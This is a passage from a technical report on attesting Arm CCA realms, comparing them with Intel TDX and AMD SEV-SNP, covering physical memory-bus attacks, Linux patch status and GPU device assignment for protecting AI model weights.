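| Lifecycle state | None for the main state, but the lower byte may have a new meaning |
| Platform keys | A new registry, or a root key and certificate-checking code |
| Firmware reference values | New component names, hashes and signers |
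| Platform config | A new mask and a new rule for reading the bits |
| Update log and peer signers | New code, if the chip uses them |
| Revocation | A new source of notices |

A verifier can reuse almost all of its realm checks across different vendors' CCA platforms, but its platform checks need mostly new data and some new code for each. Frost and colleagues expect each implementation to have a profile document explaining its choices, which somebody has to read and translate into policy. CCA's format and its description of the guest are therefore vendor-neutral, but a verifier still appraises each vendor's platform separately.

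This is still much less work than moving from AMD to Intel, which requires a new parser, a new certificate chain and a new way to calculate the expected guest measurement. AMD's report and the sample CCA token both use elliptic-curve signatures on the P-384 curve, but encode them differently. AMD stores each half of the signature in 72 bytes, with the least significant byte first, while COSE uses 48 bytes, with the most significant byte first, so code written for one would reject every genuine signature in the other.

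Shared formats may also make parsers safer. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues argue that each vendor's own verification library gets less scrutiny than a common one would. They also found that cloud providers introduce further differences. The verifier Trustee treats TDX on a bare server and TDX on Microsoft's Azure as separate platforms, because Azure wraps the evidence in a virtual Trusted Platform Module. Trustee does the same for SEV-SNP. If clouds wrapped CCA tokens in this way, a verifier might need new code for each cloud even if the chips were identical.

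### TDX and the Entity Attestation Token

Frost and colleagues cite the TDX profile by Kostal and colleagues as another profile of the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), the framework behind the CCA token. That profile describes the attestation result, in signed JSON, that a verifier issues after checking a TDX quote. TDX servers send the evidence itself as a binary quote, in a different format from Arm's. The profile therefore helps the key service, but the verifier must still parse the quote.

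The profile, an individual draft that expired in June 2025, also includes sample results from two verification services, Intel Trust Authority and Microsoft Azure Attestation. The results share a format, but going by their timestamps, Intel's is valid for five minutes and Microsoft's for eight hours. A key service that accepted both until they expired would accept much older results from Microsoft than from Intel.

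One field in Intel's sample also doesn't match its definition. The TDX module's version is supposed to come from the first two bytes of a longer field. In the sample, those bytes are 02 and 01, which make 258 or 513 depending on the byte order, but the version is listed as 2, the value of the first byte alone. In Microsoft's sample, the second byte is 00, so reading one byte or two can give the same version, and a programmer who tested only with that sample wouldn't notice the problem.

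A newer draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), also covers results for attached GPUs. It distinguishes between claims the verifier copied from the evidence and claims the verifier added. The result can also include a public key from inside the guest, which the key service can use to encrypt its secrets. With this profile, the developer in the running example could apply the same policy to results from different verification services.

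The profile by Beaney and colleagues comes closer to putting Intel's evidence itself into EAT. It allows evidence in EAT form, marked with the same content code, 263, as the two entries in a CCA token, so general software could recognise both as signed EATs. But EAT is one of several evidence formats in the profile, and the measurements inside would still be Intel's own. Version 07, also an individual draft, was due to expire on 29 November 2026.

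The formats for reference values may converge sooner than those for evidence. The Intel profile and the CCA endorsement draft both build on CoRIM, and *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT* (Glaze, 2025) proposes the same for AMD. Verifiers still need to handle masks carefully. Beaney and colleagues describe a mask as indicating which bits to ignore, without saying whether a 1 or a 0 marks an ignored bit. In the CCA sample, the mask ffffffff means that the verifier compares every bit. If a programmer took a 1 to mean "ignore", the verifier would accept any platform config.

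### The 2025 attacks on the memory bus

In all three designs, the verifier trusts a key because the chip's vendor vouches for it. In 2025, several groups of researchers demonstrated attacks that rely on physical access to the server. Wiretap and Battering RAM applied to an older generation of Intel servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the problem to current servers with DDR5 memory.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between processor and memory. The memory encryption was deterministic, meaning that the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted bytes. This leaked enough information for the researchers to recover a PCK from an Intel server that Intel's status system rated up to date.

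With that key, the researchers could approve their own attestation key and sign TDX quotes for software that ran with no protection. The certificate and the status were genuine, but a verifier could not tell from them that the key now also existed outside the chip. On AMD's newest servers, the researchers recovered signing keys from inside a confidential guest but did not report extracting AMD's chip key.

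AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change the memory encryption on existing processors. A policy that requires the latest firmware therefore doesn't protect against this attack.

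The vendors' position is consistent, but it fits the running example badly. Asad and colleagues point out that the company that runs the hypervisor in a cloud usually also houses the hardware. Under the threat model, the company is untrusted as the hypervisor's operator but trusted as the hardware's keeper. A developer who fears that the operator itself might steal the model can't easily make that distinction.

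### Whether the attacks carry over to CCA

Chuang and colleagues tested Intel and AMD processors, so their measurements don't apply directly to Arm chips. The general lesson still applies, because neither a CCA endorsement nor an Intel certificate can show that a key has been copied.

How exposed a CCA server would be depends on where each secret is stored:

- The platform key is probably safer than Intel's PCK was. It stays in the HES, and a bus attacker can't observe it as long as the HES does its work in memory on the chip.
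- The RAK is more exposed because the HES hands it to the RMM. If the RMM keeps it in external memory, it crosses the same kind of bus that the researchers observed. A thief could then forge realm tokens without ever touching the platform key.
- A realm's own secrets, including the model's weights and their decryption key, are in the server's main memory. This is the same position as the AMD guest whose keys the researchers recovered.

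Whether an attacker who observes the memory bus can recover the RAK and the realm's secrets depends on the chip's memory encryption, which each vendor chooses. The platform config claim can include a memory protection level, but a developer can't tell from the draft's levels whether the encryption is deterministic and would have to ask the chip vendor. Integrity protection alone wouldn't stop this attacker, who only reads the bus and changes nothing.

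Some operators of x86 systems have responded by accepting only processors they know are in a secure building. CCA's reference profile suits this approach because the verifier already keeps a list of platform keys and can limit it to servers in approved data centres. But if the vendor uses one platform key for a group of chips, the verifier can't distinguish a server in a guarded building from one in an attacker's workshop when both have chips from that group.

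Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, propose a signed statement that a particular Intel server platform belongs to a named owner. Either the owner, a cloud provider or a fleet manager signs it, rather than Intel. The draft has no built-in way to revoke the statement, so it relies on an expiry date, which Intel's tool sets five years ahead by default. A key service that required the statement could reject a key stolen from a machine that no recognised cloud owns, but it would still accept a key that the named owner had extracted from its own server.

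## Arm confidential computing in AI servers

To run a model in a realm, a developer needs a server chip that supports CCA, host software that can start realms on it, and a provider that rents out realms and publishes the information a verifier needs. The chips now exist and most of the software is written. But NVIDIA's platform documentation and Microsoft's announcements for their CCA chips don't describe any realm that a customer can rent and attest.

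### Vera, Cobalt 200 and MONAKA

Vera is NVIDIA's Arm server processor, designed to work with the company's GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Cobalt 200 is Microsoft's Arm processor for its Azure cloud.

| | NVIDIA Vera | Microsoft Cobalt 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | NVIDIA maintains CCA patches and hardware workarounds for it | In Microsoft's data centres since November 2025 |
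| Host software for realms | Patches in NVIDIA's own version of Linux | Not described in the announcements |
| Realms for rent | None described in the platform documentation | None in the 2026 preview |
| Token profile, platform keys, reference values | None in the platform documentation | None in the announcements |

NVIDIA's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations Addendum* lists more than 40 CCA patches that the main Linux kernel does not yet include. In January 2026, an NVIDIA developer described an earlier set of patches as enabling CCA on Vera (ianm-nv, 2026, *Add ARM CCA host support*).

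Some of these patches would affect a verifier. One adds support for Memory Encryption Context identifiers, so Vera can probably encrypt different realms with different keys. Another group supports live firmware activation, which NVIDIA lists as a required kernel setting for Vera. If operators use it to replace measured firmware, a verifier will need the update log, which the CCA token does not contain.

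Vera's tokens may also follow the older format. Most of the patches on NVIDIA's list date from October 2025, before Arm's Linux developers moved to version 2.0 of the RMM specification. One of the patches forces realms to use 4 KB pages, a restriction that version 2.0 removes. A verifier for Vera should therefore support both the 2023 and the 2024 profiles until NVIDIA says which one it uses.

Microsoft announced CCA support when it introduced its Cobalt 200 chip. Bilgin and Stemen (2025) wrote in *Announcing Cobalt 200* that the first production servers were live and that customers would get access in 2026. The chip has 132 cores and a memory controller that Microsoft designed, which encrypts memory by default.

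At its 2026 Build conference, Microsoft opened a preview of Cobalt 200 virtual machines in eight regions. In the announcement, Microsoft recommends them for AI inference and for running AI agents. It mentions their memory encryption, but not CCA, confidential virtual machines or attestation. Encryption alone doesn't stop the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's data, because the processor decrypts the data for any software with permission to read it.

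If Microsoft offers realms on Cobalt 200, it will have designed the chip and will also operate the server, so a developer who distrusts the company will need an outside check on the platform keys.

Fujitsu's MONAKA processor, which prompted the questions about platform keys in an earlier section, was still in development in 2025. Employees of Fujitsu, Ampere and NVIDIA are on the distribution list for Arm's Linux patches, so these chip makers are at least following the work.

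### What Linux supports

Linux can already run inside a realm, probably since version 6.13. Marinas (2024) accepted the guest patches in October 2024, in *Support for running as a guest in Arm CCA*, and they would normally have gone into the next release, which was 6.13. NVIDIA's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations* also lists 6.13 as the first release with this code, but Arm developer Price (2025) lists 6.14 in *Support for Arm CCA in KVM*.

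One of the merged patches is titled "Enforce bounce buffers for realm DMA". DMA, or direct memory access, lets a device read and write memory without involving the processor. With bounce buffers, the realm copies data for the device into memory that the host can also read, and the device works on the copy. A realm can therefore use a GPU today, but it has to encrypt the model's weights before copying them, and the GPU must be able to decrypt them.

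Host support has taken longer. It requires changes to KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and the specification those changes must follow has itself kept changing. When Price posted version 12 of the patches in December 2025, the KVM maintainer Zyngier (2025), replying to *Support for Arm CCA in KVM*, wrote that he would rather not look at anything that did not target version 2.0 of the RMM. Price switched to RMM 2.0 in version 13 of the patches, in March 2026.

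By 15 July 2026 the work had reached version 15. Price had split it in two, with 37 patches for KVM on top of six patches that let Linux find and configure the RMM. Other code, including the code for assigning devices to realms, can then use the lower layer without depending on KVM's realm support. Version 16, on 3 August, was again a single series, with 45 patches.

At least part of this has since reached the main kernel. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux Kernel Daily* (2026), a summary of kernel changes, lists "initial Arm RMM support" under 20 and 21 October. The dates suggest that this support is part of Linux 7.4, which was at its second release candidate on 8 November. The description fits the six lower-layer patches better than the KVM ones. If only those six were merged, an operator still needs a modified kernel to host realms.

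These revisions also affect the RIM, which depends on the order in which the host builds the realm. Version 12 moved control of the construction stages from the program that sets up the virtual machine to KVM. Version 15 explicitly selects SHA-256 as the realm's hash algorithm. An owner who calculates an expected RIM therefore needs to know both which kernel and which RMM the host runs.

The set-up program also needs changes. *Add Realm support to QEMU-VMM* (Poirier, 2026) is a first round of patches for QEMU, the set-up program that many Linux hosts use. Poirier tested the patches on an emulated Arm server.

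### How a realm admits a GPU

To avoid the extra copying and encryption, a realm has to give the GPU access to the realm's memory. *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026), written for the engineering company Linaro, explains the hardware involved. A device's memory accesses go through the System Memory Management Unit (SMMU), which checks them against the same Granule Protection Table used for the processor's accesses. An extension called Realm Management Extension Device Assignment lets a realm lift the default block on a device and binds the device to that realm alone.

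The GPU also has to support TDISP, an industry protocol for attaching devices to confidential virtual machines. A security manager inside the GPU handles the device's side of the protocol. Three sets of Linux patches from April 2026 show how the parts fit together:

1. **Connect.** The host reads the GPU's certificates and registers the GPU's public key with the RMM, as Kumar K.V (2026), in *Host-side Arm CCA IDE setup via connect/disconnect callbacks*, describes. The RMM and the GPU then set up encryption for the PCIe link between them, so that nobody can read the traffic by tapping the connection.
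2. **Lock.** The realm asks for the GPU's configuration to be locked, so that the host can't change it during the checks.
3. **Collect.** The GPU supplies its certificates, its measurements and a report on the interface it offers to the realm. The host stores copies and passes them to the realm on request, according to Kumar K.V's *Implement host-side support for Arm CCA TDISP setup*.
4. **Compare.** The host could have altered these copies. The realm therefore hashes them and compares the results with digests from the RMM, a step in Kumar K.V's *Arm CCA guest TDISP lock/accept flow*.
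5. **Appraise.** The realm or an outside verifier checks the certificates and compares the measurements with reference values.
6. **Accept.** The realm gives its consent. The RMM moves the GPU into its running state and enables its path through the SMMU, and the GPU can then read and write the realm's memory.

If the GPU's security manager later detects a forbidden configuration change, it puts the GPU into an error state. Only a reset can end that state, and the reset clears any confidential data from the device.

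Matching digests in step 4 show that the realm has the same evidence that the RMM received from the device. A GPU with outdated or malicious firmware would still pass this comparison, and only the appraisal in step 5 would reveal the problem.

Mordaunt writes that realms typically leave the appraisal to a third-party verifier but can do it themselves. A realm that does its own appraisal needs the GPU maker's root key and reference values. If the developer builds the reference values into the image, every approved GPU firmware update requires a new image with a different RIM. But the key service then only has to check the CCA token, because the RIM shows that the realm contains the developer's GPU checks. An outside verifier can add a reference value without a new image, but it has to receive the GPU's evidence together with the token.

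### What the CCA token covers

None of the realm token's nine claims describes an assigned device, so the evidence for a realm with a GPU comes in two parts:

| Question | Evidence | Part of the CCA token? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the server's processor genuine and in the secured state? | Platform token | Yes |
| Which RMM controls the GPU's access? | Firmware measurements in the platform token | Yes |
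| Does the platform allow realms to use devices? | Platform config claim | Yes, in the vendor's own encoding |
| Does the realm contain the code that checks the GPU? | RIM, plus the REMs for code loaded later | Yes |
| Is the GPU genuine? | The GPU's certificates | No |
| Which firmware and settings does the GPU have? | The GPU's signed measurements | No |
| Which of its registers and memory ranges will the realm use? | The GPU's interface report | No |

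This division suits realms because one may have a GPU while another has none, and a realm can admit a device long after the RMM obtained the platform token. Listing every GPU in the platform token would also reveal each tenant's devices to the others.

The optional platform extension claim (2404) is for a different kind of component, such as a memory device that shares memory coherently with the processor. "Coherently" means the hardware keeps the device's and the processor's views of the data consistent, so software can use the added memory much like the server's own.

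Suppose an operator adds 512 GB of such memory to a running server. The host chooses which physical pages a realm gets, and some of them could be on the new device. The realm would have no part in that choice and might not be informed that its data was there. The device's identity therefore matters to every realm on the server, which is a good reason to report it in the platform token. A GPU, by contrast, can access only the realm that accepted it.

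The verifier has to treat a listed component as part of the platform and decide whether to trust it. If the claim is missing, the verifier can't assume that the server has no such devices, because the claim is optional and the platform token may be older than the device.

Some GPUs have features of both groups. NVIDIA connects its Arm processors to GPUs through a coherent link, so a GPU on such a board can be an accelerator for one realm and also hold memory that the processor can address. The April patches for setting up the device link mention only non-coherent streams. A developer who wants to use such a GPU should ask the vendor whether its evidence comes through device assignment, the platform extension claim or both.

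### Releasing model weights to a realm with a GPU

In the running example, the key service should now release the model's decryption key only if the realm, the server and the GPU all pass. The exchange below uses an Acme server with raw public keys and the delegated model, and a GPU that supports device assignment. Neither CCA draft prescribes how to combine the two kinds of evidence, so the developer and the key service have to agree on these steps themselves:

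1. The key service sends a 64-byte nonce.
2. The realm locks the GPU and requests fresh signed measurements, with a hash of the nonce as the GPU's challenge.
3. The realm compares the GPU's evidence with the RMM's digests and stops if they differ.
4. The realm creates a new key pair and requests a CCA token with the challenge shown below.
5. The realm sends the token, its new public key and the GPU's evidence to the key service, which forwards them to the verifier.
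6. The verifier appraises everything and returns a signed result.
7. The key service encrypts the model's decryption key to the realm's public key.
8. The realm accepts the GPU, decrypts the weights and loads them onto it.

```
challenge = SHA-512(nonce || realm's public key || SHA-512(GPU evidence))
```

The GPU stays locked from step 2 to step 8, so the realm accepts the same configuration that the verifier approved. If the host resets the GPU in between, the realm has to start again.

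Suppose the GPU maker's root key signs an intermediate certificate, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for each GPU. Suppose also that Acme signs its CoRIM files and that the GPU maker's revocation list and reference values lead back to its root key. The key service and the verifier then rely on nine signatures:

| What is signed | Signing key | Why the checker trusts that key |
|---|---|---|
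| Acme's key records and reference values | Acme's endorsement key | The verifier stored it in advance |
| Platform token | The server's platform key | Acme's key record |
| Realm token | The RAK | Its hash is in the platform token |
| Intermediate GPU certificate | The GPU maker's root key | The verifier stored it in advance |
| The GPU's own certificate | The intermediate key | The intermediate certificate |
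| The GPU's measurements | The GPU's private key | The GPU's own certificate |
| GPU revocation list | A key of the GPU maker | A chain to the GPU maker's root |
| GPU reference values | A key of the GPU maker | A chain to the GPU maker's root |
| Attestation result | The verifier's key | The key service stored it in advance |

Only three of these keys have to be in place beforehand: Acme's endorsement key, the GPU maker's root key and the verifier's public key. The developer supplies the expected RIM for its own image and can enter it in the verifier directly.

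In a server with eight GPUs of the same model, each GPU after the first adds two signatures, one on its certificate and one on its measurements, for a total of 23. If the GPUs exchange data through separate switches, the developer also needs to know how that traffic is protected.

Besides checking the nine signatures, the verifier has to follow the CPU sequence, including the binding and lifecycle state checks. For the GPU, it has to confirm that the measurements contain the right challenge, that nobody has revoked the certificates and that confidential mode is on. A genuine GPU with confidential mode off might let the host read the weights from its memory.

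### Evidence from two different machines

Suppose a dishonest operator has two servers. Server A runs the developer's image in a genuine realm, but its GPU runs firmware altered to copy out the weights. Server B has a genuine GPU with approved firmware. The operator wants to combine the CCA token from server A with the GPU evidence from server B.

Checking the signatures wouldn't reveal the swap, since both sets of evidence are genuine. Nor would checking the nonce, because the operator can forward the GPU's challenge to server B and get a fresh answer. The CCA token has no claim that names a GPU, and a GPU's certificate identifies the GPU but not its server. If the verifier appraised the two parts separately, it would pass both, and the weights would go to the altered GPU.

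In the exchange above, the realm and the verifier can each detect the swap. The toy hash from the earlier examples, (7 × value + 5) mod 97, shows how. In this example, the evidence from the two GPUs is 12 and 30, the nonce is 10 and the realm's public key is 4. For simplicity, the toy challenge is the hash of a sum instead of values joined end to end.

| | Server A's GPU | Server B's GPU |
|---|---|---|
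| Evidence | 12 | 30 |
| Hash of the evidence | 89 | 21 |
| Sum of nonce, public key and hash | 103 | 35 |
| Challenge | 47 | 56 |

If the host gives the realm server B's evidence, the realm calculates 21 from it. The RMM reports 89 because it has communicated with the GPU in server A. The two values differ, so the realm stops before it requests a token.

The operator could instead let the realm see the true evidence and replace it on the way to the key service. The realm token then contains the challenge 47, but the verifier calculates 56 from the evidence it received, so it rejects the request. The operator can't change the 47 without invalidating the realm token's signature.

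A more determined operator could relay the RMM's entire session to server B's GPU. The RMM would then report 21, and both comparisons would succeed. However, in that session the RMM and server B's GPU also agree on the encryption keys for the PCIe link. The altered GPU in server A doesn't have those keys, so it can't read what the realm sends. For a device without an encrypted link, such as one inside the processor's package, the RMM needs another way to identify the device.

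The verifier can count on the realm's software to make the comparison because that software is in the measured image. But an attacker who takes over the realm after it starts could skip the comparison and submit evidence from any GPU.

### Whether protection reaches GPU memory

Whether a realm's protection extends to a GPU depends on the RMM specification and the hardware, so differing accounts of CCA can both be right. A survey from May 2026 states that this protection does not natively extend to GPU memory, while Mordaunt describes a way for a realm to use an attested GPU directly.

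Two academic prototypes from 2024 addressed the problem before Arm's own solution was ready. ACAI extended CCA's protections to accesses by separate accelerators, and its developers tested it with a GPU and an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reprogrammed. CAGE protected work on GPUs that share main memory with the processor, as in most Arm devices, and slowed it down by 2.45% on average. Neither team had a processor with CCA, so they used simulation and older Arm hardware.

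Arm's specification has since changed as follows:

| RMM specification | Can a realm admit a device? | Linux patches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No | None |
| 1.1, alpha 12 | Yes | 38 patches, July 2025 |
| 2.0, beta 1 | Yes, if the RMM reports the feature | 41 patches in three series, April 2026 |

Gilbert and Poulose (2023) covered the limitation in version 1.0 in their discussion of *Support for Arm CCA VMs on Linux*, when Arm first presented its Linux patches. Kumar K.V's *ARM CCA Device Assignment support* was the first attempt to remove that limitation in Linux, and TF-RMM's *Change-log and Release notes* records matching support in the reference firmware. The Linux patches for device assignment were still requests for comments in April 2026, meaning their author wanted feedback and was not yet asking for them to be merged.

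The base patches for KVM don't include device assignment. Version 16 still contains a patch called "Prevent Device mappings for realms", and NVIDIA's list for Vera has one with the same name. With only the patches on that list, a Vera server can apparently host realms but can't give them direct access to a GPU. A realm on such a server would have to use bounce buffers.

Even with version 2.0 of the RMM firmware, a GPU can join a realm only if the processor's SMMU supports device assignment and the GPU supports TDISP. An older GPU, or any GPU in an older server, would stay outside the realm.

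The survey's statement is still true in a narrower sense. The RMM controls access to the GPU's protected registers, but once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the GPU itself has to protect them from other software. The CCA token contains no evidence of how well the GPU does this, so the key service also needs the GPU's measurements.
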